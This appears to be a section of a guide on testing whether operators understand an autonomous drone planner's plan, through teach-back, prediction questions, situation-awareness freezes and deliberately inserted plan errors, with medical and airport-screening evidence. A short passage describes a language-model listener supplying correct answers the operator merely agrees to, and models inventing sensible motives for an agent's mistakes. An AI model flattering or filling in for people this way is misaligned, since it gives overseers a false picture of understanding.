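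The answer is wrong, but it fits with everything else the operator believes. A drone that hovered after losing its radio link would still turn home at 30 per cent battery, so the operator's correct answer about the battery did not reveal the mistake. Many drones hover when they lose contact, and the operator may have flown one. If the colleague had accepted the first answer, the operator would have launched without checking the weather along the route home. After a lost link, they would have expected to find the drone where they last saw it.

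The colleague says, "It doesn't wait for the signal. It keeps searching for 60 seconds, and if the link is still down, it flies home along this route." The colleague shows the route on the map, hides it, and asks how the operator will check the fog over B. After the operator answers, the colleague returns to the lost link and asks what the rule means for the operator.

"It keeps taking photographs for a minute," the operator says. "If the signal comes back in that time, nothing changes. If it doesn't, the drone comes home on the fixed route and I can't redirect it. So I need the weather for that route before we launch, and I haven't got it."

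The colleague had not mentioned the weather, so the last sentence is better evidence of understanding than the rest. Because the correction changed how two rules fit together, the colleague also asks what happens if the battery reaches 30 per cent during the 60 seconds. The operator correctly answers that the drone turns home at once.

Finally, the colleague asks whether the operator would change anything. The operator points out that the fixed route crosses a ridge where fog often gathers, and suggests another route. If the planner changes the route, the key has to change too, and the operator must explain the new lost-link item before the flight. The operator needs to repeat other items only if the change affects them.

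The record should include each operator's first explanation as well as the last. If several operators initially say that the drone hovers, the briefing's designer should know that the briefing can be misunderstood that way.

### Prompts, channel and listener

An open request should come before any specific questions. An operator who is asked "What does the drone do if the radio link fails?" learns that the plan has a rule for this and that it matters, so their answer can't show whether they would have thought of it themselves. Specific questions are still useful afterward, because an operator may leave out something they know when answering an open request. In the example, the colleague starts with the open request and uses a narrower question only for the item that was vague. For a long plan, the listener can divide the open request into stages, such as take-off and the first sector, without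 naming the rules that apply in each.

A spoken teach-back is quicker than a typed one, leaves the operator's hands free, and lets the listener hear hesitation. It also makes it harder for the operator to paste in a paragraph of the plan instead of explaining it. A typed teach-back leaves a record without extra work and gives the operator time to organise their thoughts, which may help people working in a second language.

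Having a listener present may matter as much as the channel. In Chromik and colleagues' loan experiment, participants with a moderator present spent longer on their written explanations than the online group did, and lost more confidence in their understanding. The moderator may not have caused the difference, because the two groups came from different places, but someone typing alone can easily do the minimum.

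Medical research offers limited help with this choice. *Teach Back Techniques in Telehealth* (2026), a systematic review, found only ten studies that met its criteria. One trial in Talevski and colleagues' review involved 637 callers to an Australian telephone health service. Callers whose nurse used teach-back had 2.44 times the odds of feeling confident to act on the advice, but the result was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). The trial compared teach-back with an ordinary call, so it doesn't show whether typing would have worked as well.

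A human listener can follow up on an odd remark and notice when an operator is bluffing. But a colleague may share the operator's wrong belief, or hesitate to press someone senior. The answer key helps with shared wrong beliefs, provided the listener marks the answers against it rather than from memory.

An operator can do a teach-back with a language model at any hour, without worrying about rank. The model's main weakness as a listener is that it can be too helpful. If the operator says, "So it hovers until the link comes back, right?" and the model replies with the correct rule, the operator only has to agree. The transcript will then contain a correct account of the lost-link procedure that came entirely from the model. A model may also fill in a vague answer while summarising it, turning "it looks after itself" into a full description of the route home.

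*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) identifies a similar problem in ordinary conversations with AI. How people talked to an assistant was correlated with how well they did after losing access to it. But getting people to voice more of their reasoning is not enough, because someone who thinks aloud to verify an idea can still prompt the assistant to answer directly. Two remarks that both look like reasoning can therefore leave the person with very different amounts of work. The study did not test whether changing how people talk would improve their later performance.

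Until the operator has finished, a model listening to a teach-back should ask only neutral questions and should not confirm, complete or summarise anything. After each correction it has to ask again, and only the operator's own words should count. It should judge the answers against the answer key instead of its own reading of the plan, since the models in Raval and colleagues' experiment invented sensible motives for an agent's wrong actions.

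### What the borrowed evidence supports

The evidence for using teach-back with operators comes from other fields, mostly medicine. There appears to be no experiment in which operators restated an autonomous system's plan, were corrected, and restated it again. In the closest experiments, people described how a game-playing agent behaved.

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), some participants saw only an agent's actions and their results in a simple strategy game. Others also saw a map of what had most influenced each choice, a chart of the rewards the agent expected from each action, or both. The researchers judged participants' mental models from their predictions and their answers to a question after the task. Only the group that saw both the map and the chart did significantly better than the group that saw neither.

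In *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), 30 people learned about an agent playing the strategy game StarCraft, predicted its next action and then explained its behaviour in their own words. The researchers sorted the resulting 240 explanations by content. Both experiments show that people can describe an agent's behaviour in words that researchers can analyse. Neither corrected participants and let them try again, so the full teach-back loop remains untested.

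Roboticists have tried part of a teach-back in reverse, with the robot repeating the person's instructions. In *Laying Down the Yellow Brick Road* (2017), people gave spoken instructions to a robot whose replies came from a hidden human. In the first experiment, the robot often said only "Executing" and "Done". In the second, it said "ok" and then repeated or paraphrased the instruction. People in the second experiment seemed less likely to assume that something had gone wrong and try a different approach, though the researchers had not yet confirmed this with measurements.

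Medicine has far more evidence. Of the 20 studies in Talevski and colleagues' review, 19 found teach-back effective for at least one outcome, but the reviewers rated only four as strong and rated seven as weak. Şenol and colleagues' review covers nine randomised trials with 1,299 participants, all involving parents or other carers of children. The table shows results from six studies that measured knowledge or performance.

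| People and task | What the comparison group received | Result with teach-back | Result without | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 245 carers giving liquid medicine | Standard counselling | 5.4% made an error with daily medicines | 47.8% | Şenol and colleagues |
| 198 carers giving a new liquid medicine after a hospital stay | Standard counselling | 30.4% made a dosing error | 54.2% | Şenol and colleagues |
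| 149 parents or guardians learning a safe dose of a common painkiller | Standard care | 71% knew a safe dose two to three days later | 45% | Şenol and colleagues |
| 85 carers applying toothpaste for young children | The same visual aids, without teach-back | No significant difference in accuracy | | Şenol and colleagues |
| 209 emergency patients recalling discharge instructions | Discharge instructions without teach-back | 82.1% recall | 70.0% | Talevski and colleagues |
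| 171 people with diabetes learning about their condition | The same education, without teach-back | Better recall at once, no better after two weeks | | Talevski and colleagues |

The gains in the first two rows are hard to credit to teach-back alone. Carers in those groups also received instructions with pictures and a demonstration of the dose, and those in the first trial received a standard dosing tool. The painkiller trial combined teach-back with a simplified handout and a syringe. Only 35 of the 66 people in its teach-back group answered the follow-up questions, compared with 62 of 83 in the other group. Şenol and colleagues judged none of the main results they assessed to be at low risk of bias.

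Studies that isolate the effect of teach-back show weaker results. The toothpaste trial found no significant benefit from adding it to visual aids, perhaps because a picture of the right amount is already hard to misunderstand. In another small trial, on diabetes care, teach-back was not clearly better than multimedia lessons. A 2026 meta-analysis of research with adults, cited by Şenol and colleagues, found no consistent effect on knowledge, although people became more confident in managing their health and followed advice better.

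Better support comes from a randomised trial that Talevski and colleagues rated as strong in their review. It involved 408 emergency patients with low health literacy (difficulty understanding and using health information). Nurses used teach-back when giving one group its discharge instructions. That group understood its medicines, self-care and follow-up appointments better than patients who received standard instructions, but was no more satisfied. So teach-back can help by itself, at least with spoken instructions that people would otherwise hear only once.

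The diabetes study in the last row suggests that the memory benefit can fade within two weeks. This matters little if the drone takes off ten minutes after the check, but if a software agent runs under the same plan for months, an operator who passed in January may have forgotten the critical items by March.

A larger gap is that these studies measured how well teach-back teaches. A check on operators must also detect people who do not understand. The trials did not report how many patients gave answers the listener accepted but still held a wrong belief. A nurse who accepts vague answers could complete every teach-back and raise the average score without noticing the patients who remain confused.

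It is also uncertain how much time a teach-back adds. AHRQ's *Tool: Teach-Back*, guidance from a US government health agency, says the method may take longer while people are learning to use it, but that misunderstandings waste more time later. Lesson times in the reviewed studies are a poor guide for operators, because some programmes included hours of teaching as well as the check. In one, breast cancer patients attended eight to 11 sessions of up to two hours each. An operator's explanation of a short flight should take a few minutes, and most of the additional time will go on correcting mistakes.

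Education research helps explain why saying the plan aloud might improve understanding even before anyone corrects the operator. In 1994, Michelene Chi and colleagues studied self-explanation, in which learners put their reasoning into words as they study. Fourteen pupils, aged about 14, read a text on the human circulatory system and explained each line to themselves after reading it, while ten others read the text twice. The pupils who explained improved more, and those who explained the most were the most likely to correctly understand how blood circulates by the end. In 2018, Kiran Bisra and colleagues combined results from 64 research reports and found an average gain of 0.55 standard deviations when researchers had people explain things to themselves.

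These learners usually had the material in front of them, so they could notice when their explanation did not match it. An operator who cannot see the plan has nothing to check against. The search drone's operator could have explained to themselves many times, more fluently each time, that the drone hovers when it loses the link, and only the colleague with the key would have corrected them.

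## Asking the operator to predict what the system will do

A prediction question requires a specific answer, whereas a teach-back lets the operator choose what to mention and how to word it. For example, the operator might be asked, "The radio link fails over sector C and does not come back. Where is the drone two minutes later?" An operator who would say in a teach-back that the drone "looks after itself" has to name a place when answering this question.

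Prediction questions test whether the operator can follow the plan forward from a given moment. A what-if question, such as "What could go wrong if the drone turned home at 20 per cent battery instead of 30?", tests whether they know why the planner made the plan that way.

### What restating the plan can miss

An operator could restate the search drone's battery and lost-link rules perfectly without ever having considered which takes priority when both apply. Asking the operator to predict what the drone will do in that case makes them decide. If they expect it to finish its 60 seconds first, they have learned both rules but misunderstood the plan.

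Prediction questions also give fluent speakers less of an advantage. The drone's position at a given time is a matter of fact, so the listener doesn't have to judge whether a phrase was too vague. An operator working in a second language can answer by pointing at a map.

However, each question covers only one situation, so a set of questions will miss any wrong belief its author did not anticipate. This is another reason to begin with a teach-back, which is open-ended.

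### Writing questions that expose a wrong belief

The author of the answer key has already listed plausible wrong beliefs to decide which items are critical. The next step is to find, for each belief, a situation in which someone who holds it would answer differently from someone who knows the plan. Some natural questions don't distinguish the two. The operator in the teach-back example could have correctly answered "The link has failed and the battery has fallen to 30 per cent. What does the drone do?" while still believing that the drone hovers.

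The timing matters too. Suppose the link fails just after the drone starts photographing C, with 80 per cent battery and a ten-minute flight home. Operators with different beliefs would place the drone as follows:

| What the operator believes | 30 seconds after the link fails | Two minutes after |
|---|---|---|
| It carries on for 60 seconds, then flies home (correct) | Photographing C | On the fixed route home |
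| It hovers until the link returns | Hovering where the link failed | Hovering where the link failed |
| It flies home at once | On the fixed route home | On the fixed route home |
| It finishes the search without the link | Photographing C | Photographing C |

Asking what the drone will be doing at the two-minute mark identifies an operator who wrongly expects it to hover, but not one who wrongly expects it to fly home at once. Asking about the 30-second mark doesn't identify an operator who wrongly expects it to finish the search. Asking both questions distinguishes all four beliefs.

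Three questions for the search drone could be:

| Question | Correct answer | Wrong answer and the belief it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| The link fails just after the drone starts on C and does not return. Where is the drone after 30 seconds, and after two minutes? | Photographing C, then on the fixed route home | "Over C, waiting": thinks the drone hovers without a link |
| The drone finishes C while fog still covers B. Nobody sends a command. What does it do next? | Flies into B | "It skips B and comes home": thinks the drone can detect fog |
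| Suppose the fog had been over C instead of B when the planner made the plan. In what order would the drone cover the sectors? | A, B, C | "A, C, B, as before": thinks the order is simply the shortest route |

The third is a what-if question. An operator who gets it wrong may have memorized the order, but would see no reason to change it if the fog moved.

Whoever writes the questions should work out the answers from the planner's output or a simulation before asking anyone. An open question is usually better than a choice between two options, which an operator could get right half the time by guessing. It also helps to let the operator answer "I don't know", which is more useful to the questioner than a lucky guess. The situation should be new to the operator, so they cannot answer from memory. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026), for instance, describes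 a study in which people predicted a robot's behaviour in an environment they had not seen.

Finally, someone has to tell the operator which answers were wrong, because people may not notice their own mistakes, as Chromik and colleagues' loan experiment showed.

### Freezing a simulation to ask questions

Human-factors researchers have long used similar questions to measure situation awareness during a task. The best-known method is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Mica Endsley introduced in 1988. A researcher stops a simulation without warning, hides the displays and asks the operator what is happening. Moens, Lydon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Situation Awareness*, a review of 14 earlier reviews, recommend a procedure along these lines:

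1. The researcher analyses the operator's task and writes a wide range of questions about perception, comprehension and projection.
2. The operator does three to five practice runs to get used to the method.
3. The simulation runs for at least three minutes before the first freeze. There are at least two or three freezes, at unpredictable moments three to six minutes apart.
4. At each freeze, the researcher hides the displays and any other cues, and asks about 10 to 15 questions. The freeze lasts no more than two minutes.
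5. The simulation resumes. The researcher compares the answers with those of experts who had full knowledge of the situation, and scores each level of awareness separately.

If the simulator froze while the search drone was flying from A to C, a perception question might be about the drone's battery level, a comprehension question about why it was heading for C instead of B, and a projection question about what it would do after C without a new command. *FleetScape* (2026), a study of an interface for supervising up to 15 drones at once, includes a comprehension question about why the automation has stopped on particular drones. This question is useful because an operator who has noticed only that a drone is stationary cannot answer it.

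Some projection questions are weak tests of whether an operator understands the plan. Anyone who remembers a drone's position and heading can predict where it will be in ten seconds by extending its path. A question tests knowledge of the plan only if the answer depends on a rule in the plan, preferably one that has not yet taken effect.

### Asking questions while the work continues

In the situation-present assessment method (SPAM), an experimenter asks operators questions while the task continues and everything stays in view. In *Situation Awareness As a Predictor of Performance* (Durso, Hackworth and colleagues, 1999), 12 experienced air traffic control instructors handled simulated traffic while an experimenter occasionally called them on a landline. The instructor picked up when ready, the experimenter read out a question, and a timer ran until the instructor answered. Some questions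 were about the present, such as which of two aircraft was lower, and others were about the future, such as whether two aircraft would come into conflict.

Because the displays stay visible, most answers are correct, so the main measure is how long controllers take to answer. The idea is that a controller doesn't have to memorise an aircraft's call sign if they know where to find it. In the experiment, controllers took almost ten seconds to pick up the phone and about four more to answer the question.

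SPAM suits facts that the search drone's operator can look up during the flight, such as its height limit. It would be a poor test of the lost-link rule if the rule were on screen, because a slow answer might only mean that the operator had to find it. The operator needs to know that the rule exists and what follows from it before approving a plan, and there may be no time to look it up after the link fails.

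### How good the two methods are

Moens and colleagues found more evidence for the validity of SAGAT than for any other measure of situation awareness. One test of validity is sensitivity, the percentage of studies in which a method detected a difference that the researchers expected on theoretical grounds, such as between two displays or between experts and novices. SAGAT's sensitivity was 85.5 per cent across 152 studies, and 94 per cent in the 64 studies that used it as intended. SPAM's sensitivity was 64 per cent. Scores on both methods also predicted how well people performed their tasks.

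The reviewed research found no relationship between SAGAT scores and working memory, which suggests that SAGAT is not simply a memory test, even though it hides the displays. A problem with SPAM is that its scores are related to workload. Operators can also put off a SPAM question until they are less busy, so the answers may come mostly from the calmer parts of the task.

Most of the studies that compared self-ratings with SAGAT or SPAM found no significant correlation. According to Moens and colleagues, self-ratings seem to measure people's confidence in their awareness rather than the awareness itself.

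All the evidence that Moens and colleagues cite for SAGAT's validity comes from reviews by Endsley, including *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness* (Endsley, 2021). Endsley invented SAGAT, so the reviews may not be independent, although they cover more than 200 studies by many researchers. Published studies may also use better questions than people write in everyday practice, so evidence that SAGAT is valid in general doesn't show that a particular operator's questions are good.

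Freezing the task to question the operator (SAGAT) appears to interfere less with performance than phoning the operator while the task continues (SPAM). None of 11 studies found that SAGAT harmed performance or increased workload, whereas six of 15 found that SPAM did. One explanation is that operators have nothing else to do while they answer during a freeze, but with SPAM the aircraft keep moving. Some participants still found the freezes disruptive. The questions might also change what people pay attention to afterwards, which Moens and colleagues say needs more research.

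Freezing a real flight is usually unsafe, so SAGAT is mainly suited to simulators. Before take-off, there is no task to interrupt, so the listener can hide the plan, describe a moment in the flight and ask the operator what happens next.

Durso and colleagues' experiment shows why it matters which questions are included in the score. One measure of performance was the number of actions a controller still needed to take at the end of a scenario to move all the aircraft safely out of the sector. In the SAGAT scenario, controllers who correctly answered more questions about the future had fewer actions left, while those who correctly answered more questions about the present had more left. The four who did well only on questions about the present averaged 24 remaining actions, and the two who did well only on questions about the future averaged eight.

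With so few controllers, those averages could easily change in a larger study. An expert's ratings of the controllers were less consistent, as they were related to answers about the future with SAGAT but to answers about the present with SPAM. Durso and colleagues also asked just one question per freeze, far fewer than Moens and colleagues recommend. Even so, a check on a plan should report answers about the future separately, because combining them with answers about the present could hide that an operator watches the drone closely but never thinks ahead.

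### Experiments that used questions to compare displays and training

In most research on human-machine teaming, questions like these help researchers judge a display or a training method. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviews 17 experiments that varied how much a display revealed about an automated system's workings. Nine measured situation awareness, some with questions and others with self-ratings. Several of these found that greater transparency improved it, at least in some conditions, and others found no effect.

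People who monitored a robot accompanying a squad of soldiers had better comprehension and projection when the display included information such as hazards and uncertainty. In another experiment, a robot explained its actions to the person supervising it. Including what it expected the actions to achieve, such as avoiding a collision, did not improve the person's situation awareness.

The choice of measure can change the conclusion. One experiment in the review used both SAGAT and a self-rating scale, and only SAGAT showed a benefit from transparency. It was one of six experiments in which people responded to an agent's proposals, which is the closest task in the review to an operator approving a plan, and the only one of the six that measured situation awareness. Three of the six found that transparency helped people accept good proposals and reject bad ones, but together the six provide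 little evidence about whether people understood the proposals better.

Twelve of the 17 experiments used people without expertise in the task, so trained operators might respond differently. The experiments used the questions only as a measure, and none compared people who answered questions with people who did not.

More recent experiments have used questions in the same way. In *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC?*, Qu, Fronk and colleagues (2026) had 30 people work with a four-legged robot in a cluttered room set up to resemble a search-and-rescue site. The robot scouted ahead for places that needed attention, and the participant followed to complete a task at each one. A large part of the design challenge was keeping track of the robot, which was often out of sight. Some participants used a phone with a map, and others wore augmented-reality glasses that drew the robot's position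 and path onto their view of the room.

Both displays gave the same information. On the SAGAT questions, people with the glasses were better at perceiving the robot's current state, but no better at understanding what it was doing or predicting what it would do next. They were also no more aware of their surroundings. Eye tracking suggested that the attention they no longer gave the map went to the virtual graphics rather than the room. A designer who had asked only where the robot was would have concluded that the glasses improved awareness in general.

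*Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) tested whether a robot's movements can reveal its intentions. A person and a simulated robot shared control, and the robot had to infer which goal the person wanted to reach. Halfway through a trial, participants said which goal they thought the robot had inferred. They were right in 54 per cent of trials with ordinary assistance. When the robot moved in a way designed to make its inference obvious, they were right in 96 per cent at a medium setting and 99 per cent at a high one. But the high setting was not the most popular, and some participants found it too assertive and preferred the medium one.

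*Training Human-Robot Teams by Improving Transparency Through a Virtual Spectator Interface* (Dallas, Qiang and colleagues, 2025) used questions to evaluate training. Sixty-six people supervised two simulated ground vehicles that sometimes needed help with obstacles. Each person completed one mission, reviewed parts of it with an experimenter, and then completed another. One group reviewed a replay with the hazards and the vehicles' status highlighted, another watched an ordinary screen recording, and the third heard a spoken account.

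The simulation paused five times in each mission for questions about perception, comprehension and projection. Performance improved overall after the review, with no significant difference between the three formats. Among people whose awareness had been below average in the first mission, the highlighted replay improved it most. Dallas and colleagues used the questions as a measure, but everyone had practised answering them before the second mission. No group skipped the questions, so it is impossible to tell whether answering them contributed to the overall improvement.

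### Predicting a robot's goal from part of its plan

*Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (Persiani and Hellström, 2025) used prediction questions to find out which parts of a plan are most useful to hear first. The paper was presented at a conference in 2022 and posted online in November 2025. Ten people each worked through 12 scenarios in which a warehouse robot had to collect two objects and leave by one of three doors. The robot revealed its plan one action at a time. After each action, participants chose the robot's goal from three options or said they didn't know.

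In some scenarios, the robot stated its actions in the order it would carry them out, and in others in reverse. In the rest, it started with the most informative actions, which were those that best distinguished its true plan from the other plans the listener might have in mind. In simplified form, the information gained from hearing about an action is:

information = log P(action | true plan) − log P(action)

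The first probability is the chance of hearing about the action if the robot has its true plan, and the second is that chance averaged across all the plans the listener considers possible. Suppose three plans are equally likely, and the probability is 1 if a plan includes an action and 0 if it doesn't. "I will navigate to the central corridor" appears in all three, so its value is log 1 − log 1, or zero. If "I will grab a red circle" appears only in the true plan, its value is log 1 − log ⅓, or about 1.1 with natural logarithms, and hearing it lets the listener rule out the other two plans.

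When the robot stated the most informative actions first, participants predicted the goal correctly 85 per cent of the time after hearing 20 per cent of the plan, or about two actions. To reach the same accuracy, they needed about half the plan when the robot stated it in reverse, and almost all of it when the robot used the normal order. Many plans start with the same moves, and the last actions often reveal the goal.

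The questions measured only how quickly people understood the goal, and the small study did not test whether the order affected what they did next. People can also predict the goal without knowing everything that matters about a plan. The robot had to recharge in half of the scenarios, but participants could identify the objects and the door without knowing when it would recharge. Similarly, an operator who hears that the search drone will photograph three sectors could name its goal at once and still expect it to hover after losing its link.

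The same reasoning can help someone choose prediction questions. If every plausible belief about the robot would lead the operator to the same answer, the question doesn't show which belief the operator holds, just as an action common to every plan doesn't show which plan the robot is following.

### When the questions are part of the task

Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh included questions among the things they tested in *Improving Human Situation Awareness in AI-Advised Decision Making*. In their experiment at Georgia Tech, 90 people recruited online acted as commanders of a spacecraft orbiting Mars and decided whether a probe should attempt to land. An AI adviser also assessed the landing. The researchers aimed to improve the person's side of a shared mental model by providing the information behind the AI's proposal, without explaining how the AI worked.

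One group received no information about conditions such as dust storms and satellite positions. A second group saw this information, and a third saw it and answered questions about it, such as which satellite was closest to Mars. Everyone then saw six charts of the proposed landing path, and half the participants also had to rate each chart as good, bad or "maybe". Participants made an initial decision, saw the AI's decision, and then made a final one.

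People who had information about the conditions typically agreed with the AI in 80 to 95 per cent of their initial decisions, compared with 60 to 85 per cent for people without it. The AI was always right, so people with the information were also right more often. Rating the charts did not significantly improve agreement, and people who had to rate them reported more mental demand and frustration.

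The questions could therefore have changed behaviour, but there is little evidence that they did. Srivastava and colleagues report that information about the conditions had a significant effect, but they do not separate the benefit of answering questions from the benefit of seeing the information. The questions also tested whether people had read a screen correctly, not whether they could predict what would happen. More demanding questions might have worked better.

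The experiment also cannot establish whether the information reduced overreliance, because the AI was never wrong. People without the information changed their minds to match the AI more often. Srivastava and colleagues interpret this as overreliance, but every such change corrected a mistake. Final agreement with the AI was about 90 per cent in all three groups.

In *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026) had 57 participants, all with some experience of AI, review 20 alerts from software that detects cyberattacks on drones. The software was right about 14 alerts and wrong about six. One group saw only the software's verdicts, another could explore the reasons on a dashboard, and a third could ask a language model about them. Both interfaces included a what-if tool that let participants change a value in the data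 and see whether the verdict changed. Participants made a decision before and after using their interface.

| Result | Verdict only | Dashboard | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the software | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Kept a correct first decision when the software was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |
| Made the correct decision | 62% | 74% | 71% |

Both interfaces raised accuracy, but they also made people much more likely to change a correct decision to a wrong one. Someone who agreed with every verdict without checking would have been 70 per cent accurate, and the group with the language model did barely better than that. Its members rated their understanding only slightly higher than the dashboard group did, at 3.78 compared with 3.68.

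The what-if tool was only one of several kinds of explanation in each interface, so the experiment does not show how much it contributed to these results. With this tool, participants asked the what-if questions and the software supplied the answers, which is the reverse of a comprehension check. The tool could become a check if the operator had to predict each result before seeing it. Nguyen and colleagues did not test this, but they recommend cognitive forcing functions, which are steps that make users think before they can proceed. For example, they suggest requiring an operator to match the AI's claim to a trend in the data before approving a countermeasure.

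## Inserting errors for the operator to find

Operators can explain a plan correctly, predict what the drone will do next, and still approve a bad plan because they weren't looking for a fault. To test whether they would notice one, an evaluator can insert an error into a sound plan, submit it for approval and record the operator's response. Waiting for the planner to make a real mistake would take longer and be far more dangerous.

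### What the operator knows in advance

Operators who aren't told about an inserted error will catch it only if they check the plan without prompting and understand it well enough to see what is wrong. Almost any operator will look for an error after being warned that there may be one, so the exercise then mainly tests understanding. Teachers also use erroneous examples, which they label as wrong so that learners can explain and correct them. These give practice in reasoning about errors but not in detecting them.

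If an operator approves a plan containing an inserted error, it can be useful to have a colleague mention that the plan may contain a fault. An operator who then finds the error within a minute had the necessary knowledge but did not check the plan, so explaining the plan again would not help. An operator who still cannot find it has probably misunderstood something, and a teach-back may reveal what.

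### How to alter a plan

The author first chooses a type of error. A step can be wrong, missing, superfluous or out of order. Missing steps are likely to be the hardest to notice, because the operator has to know what ought to be there. The search plan could contain any of these errors:

| Type of error | Sound plan | Altered plan | Why the altered plan fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong step | Turns home at 30% battery | Turns home at 15% battery | The flight home uses 20% |
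| Missing step | Searches for 60 seconds without a link, then flies home | Searches for 60 seconds without a link | Nothing tells the drone what to do next |
| Superfluous step | Flies home after 60 seconds without a link | Asks the operator to confirm after 60 seconds, then flies home | The operator cannot confirm without a link |
| Misordered step | Operator checks the fog over B before the drone leaves C | Operator checks the fog when the drone reaches B | The drone may already be in the fog |

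Each of these errors affects a critical item, so an operator who missed it in a real plan could lose the drone.

The error should look like something the planner might have produced. A battery threshold of 3 per cent looks like a typing mistake, so an operator could spot it without thinking about the flight home. The operator also needs enough information to detect the error. Changing the 60-second wait to 90 seconds would be unfair, because either could be right and an operator who had never seen the original plan would have no reason to object.

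The author then mixes the altered plan with sound ones, because otherwise operators soon learn to reject everything. Some of the sound plans can contain a harmless mistake, so that operators have to judge whether it matters. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) did this in an experiment on choosing unmanned vehicles for missions. In a tenth of the cases where the software recommended the right vehicle, its calculations contained a mistake that did not affect the recommendation. Participants who rejected its advice whenever they saw a mistake would therefore have made some wrong decisions.

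For each altered plan, the person running the check records a hit if the operator rejects it and identifies the fault. For each sound plan, they record a false alarm if the operator rejects it. They need both measures because an operator can avoid approving bad plans by rejecting every plan.

Soon after the operator decides, whoever inserted the error should explain what they changed, why it matters, and that the planner didn't cause it. An operator who blames the planner may trust it less and start rejecting its sound plans.

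Above all, the altered plan must never run. The safest place for it is a training system that cannot send commands to the drone. If the check must use the working system, the drone should accept only plans carrying a code that the planner issues for the sound version, and approving the altered copy should only bring up the explanation. The operator then reviews the sound plan from the beginning, because approval of one version does not apply to the other. The exercise should not delay an urgent search, and it can use a plan from an earlier search instead.

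### A fog check that comes too late

In the sound search plan, the operator checks the fog over B before the drone leaves C. The author moves this check one step later:

1. The drone photographs A.
2. The drone photographs C.
3. The drone flies to B.
4. The operator checks whether the fog over B has cleared and, if not, orders the drone home.
5. The drone photographs B.

The plan keeps every step of the original and still sounds cautious. But the drone cannot detect fog, so it could fly into a fog bank before the operator looks. The author gives the operator this plan along with five others from past searches. Four of these are unchanged, and the fifth has a harmless change, a height limit of 110 metres instead of 120. A short briefing for each search covers the weather and what the drone can detect.

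One operator rejects the altered plan and says, "I have to check B while it's still over C. By step 4 it could be in the fog." This operator has found the error. Another also rejects the plan, but says that the drone should photograph B before C. The second operator would have rejected the sound plan too, so the person running the check should not count the rejection as a hit.

An operator who asks about the 110-metre limit before approving that plan has made no mistake. Rejecting the plan counts as a false alarm, and the conversation afterwards should explain why the lower limit is harmless on that flight.

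Finding the misplaced fog check is good evidence that the operator understands item 6 of the answer key. It is weak evidence about the other items, and the same operator might still expect the drone to hover when the link fails. A few inserted errors therefore cannot replace a teach-back, which covers the whole plan.

### Fictional threats in airport X-ray images

The longest-running routine use of inserted errors is in airport security. Screeners search X-ray images of passengers' bags for prohibited items. In a technique called threat image projection, software occasionally adds a prerecorded image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a real bag. According to QinetiQ's *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)*, the company has supported the technique's regulated use for cabin baggage in the UK for more than 20 years. The idea is older than airport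 screening. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, quote the psychologist Donald Broadbent discussing it in 1964 for radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

Airports use projection partly because real bombs are extremely rare, and people are more likely to miss a target that seldom appears. Operators who approve plans from a reliable planner face a similar problem, since nearly all the plans are sound. Attention can also fade quickly. CASRA (2018), a Swiss security research centre, cites a study of projection data in which screeners' performance fell after ten minutes when their workload was high.

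The fullest evidence comes from *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025), which analysed about 1.2 million projected threats seen by 728 screeners at a European airport between July 2015 and June 2019. The software added a fictional threat to 2.9 per cent of the images, within the usual range of 1 to 4 per cent. Screeners who suspected a threat pressed a button and learned immediately whether it was fictional. If it was, they had to examine the image again without it; otherwise, officers inspected the bag.

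Buser and colleagues tested whether finding fictional threats predicts finding real ones by comparing projection results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security in their baggage. Screeners found 79 per cent of these items. Those who were better at spotting projected threats also did better in the covert tests, and their odds of success rose by almost half for each standard deviation in projection score. Earlier research had found a moderate correlation in one data set and none in another.

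Projection scores still overstated how well screeners would do with real threats. On average, screeners found a larger share of the projected threats than of the items in the covert tests. Buser and colleagues had no usable record of false alarms, because screeners reject many bags for ordinary reasons such as oversized liquids. They also had no comparison group working without projection, so they could not measure how much it improves detection.

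#### Artificial errors can be easier to spot

One reason for the inflated scores may be that some projected threats look fake. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) tested 83 professional screeners on 600 images from an airport's projection system. Some screeners saw each image with the threat, and others saw it without. In some images, the threat seemed to pass through another object, such as a bomb through the heel of a shoe, and in others it lay at an odd angle to everything around it.

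Only the odd angle made threats significantly easier to find. It affected about one image in six, and Riz à Porta and colleagues estimated that the airport's overall miss rate would rise from 11.7 to 12.8 per cent without it. The effect is small, but specialists maintain that system, and someone altering plans by hand could easily leave more obvious clues, such as a new sentence in a different style or a map that still shows the old route.

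The best precaution is to change a setting in a copy of the planner and let it produce the altered plan, so that the wording, map and timings all match. If the error has to be inserted by hand, a second person can look for clues before any operator sees the plan. The choice of plan matters as well. In earlier research by the same team, about 45 per cent of images were unrealistic when the software put threats among loose items in a tray, compared with about 7 per cent when it put them in a bag. Riz à Porta and colleagues recommend using moderately complex bags. By analogy, a fault is likely to stand out less in a plan with several rules than in one with only two or three steps.

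Another problem is that operators may learn to recognise the inserted errors. Over the four years that Buser and colleagues studied, screeners found a growing share of the projected threats. They may have become more skilled, but they may also have remembered the images. The airport replaced at least 10 per cent of its images each year, and Buser and colleagues recommend replacing more of the easy ones when the average detection rate approaches 90 per cent. An altered plan will probably become familiar faster than an X-ray image, because one operator can describe the fault to another in a sentence.

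#### What operators should know about the practice

The screeners knew that the airport was using projected threats to monitor them, but not which bags would contain one. Operators should likewise be told that some plans will contain inserted errors, but not which ones. Keeping the practice secret might produce more natural behaviour at first, but an operator who discovers it will probably tell the others. They would then have reason to resent the deception and to suspect that any odd plan is a trick.

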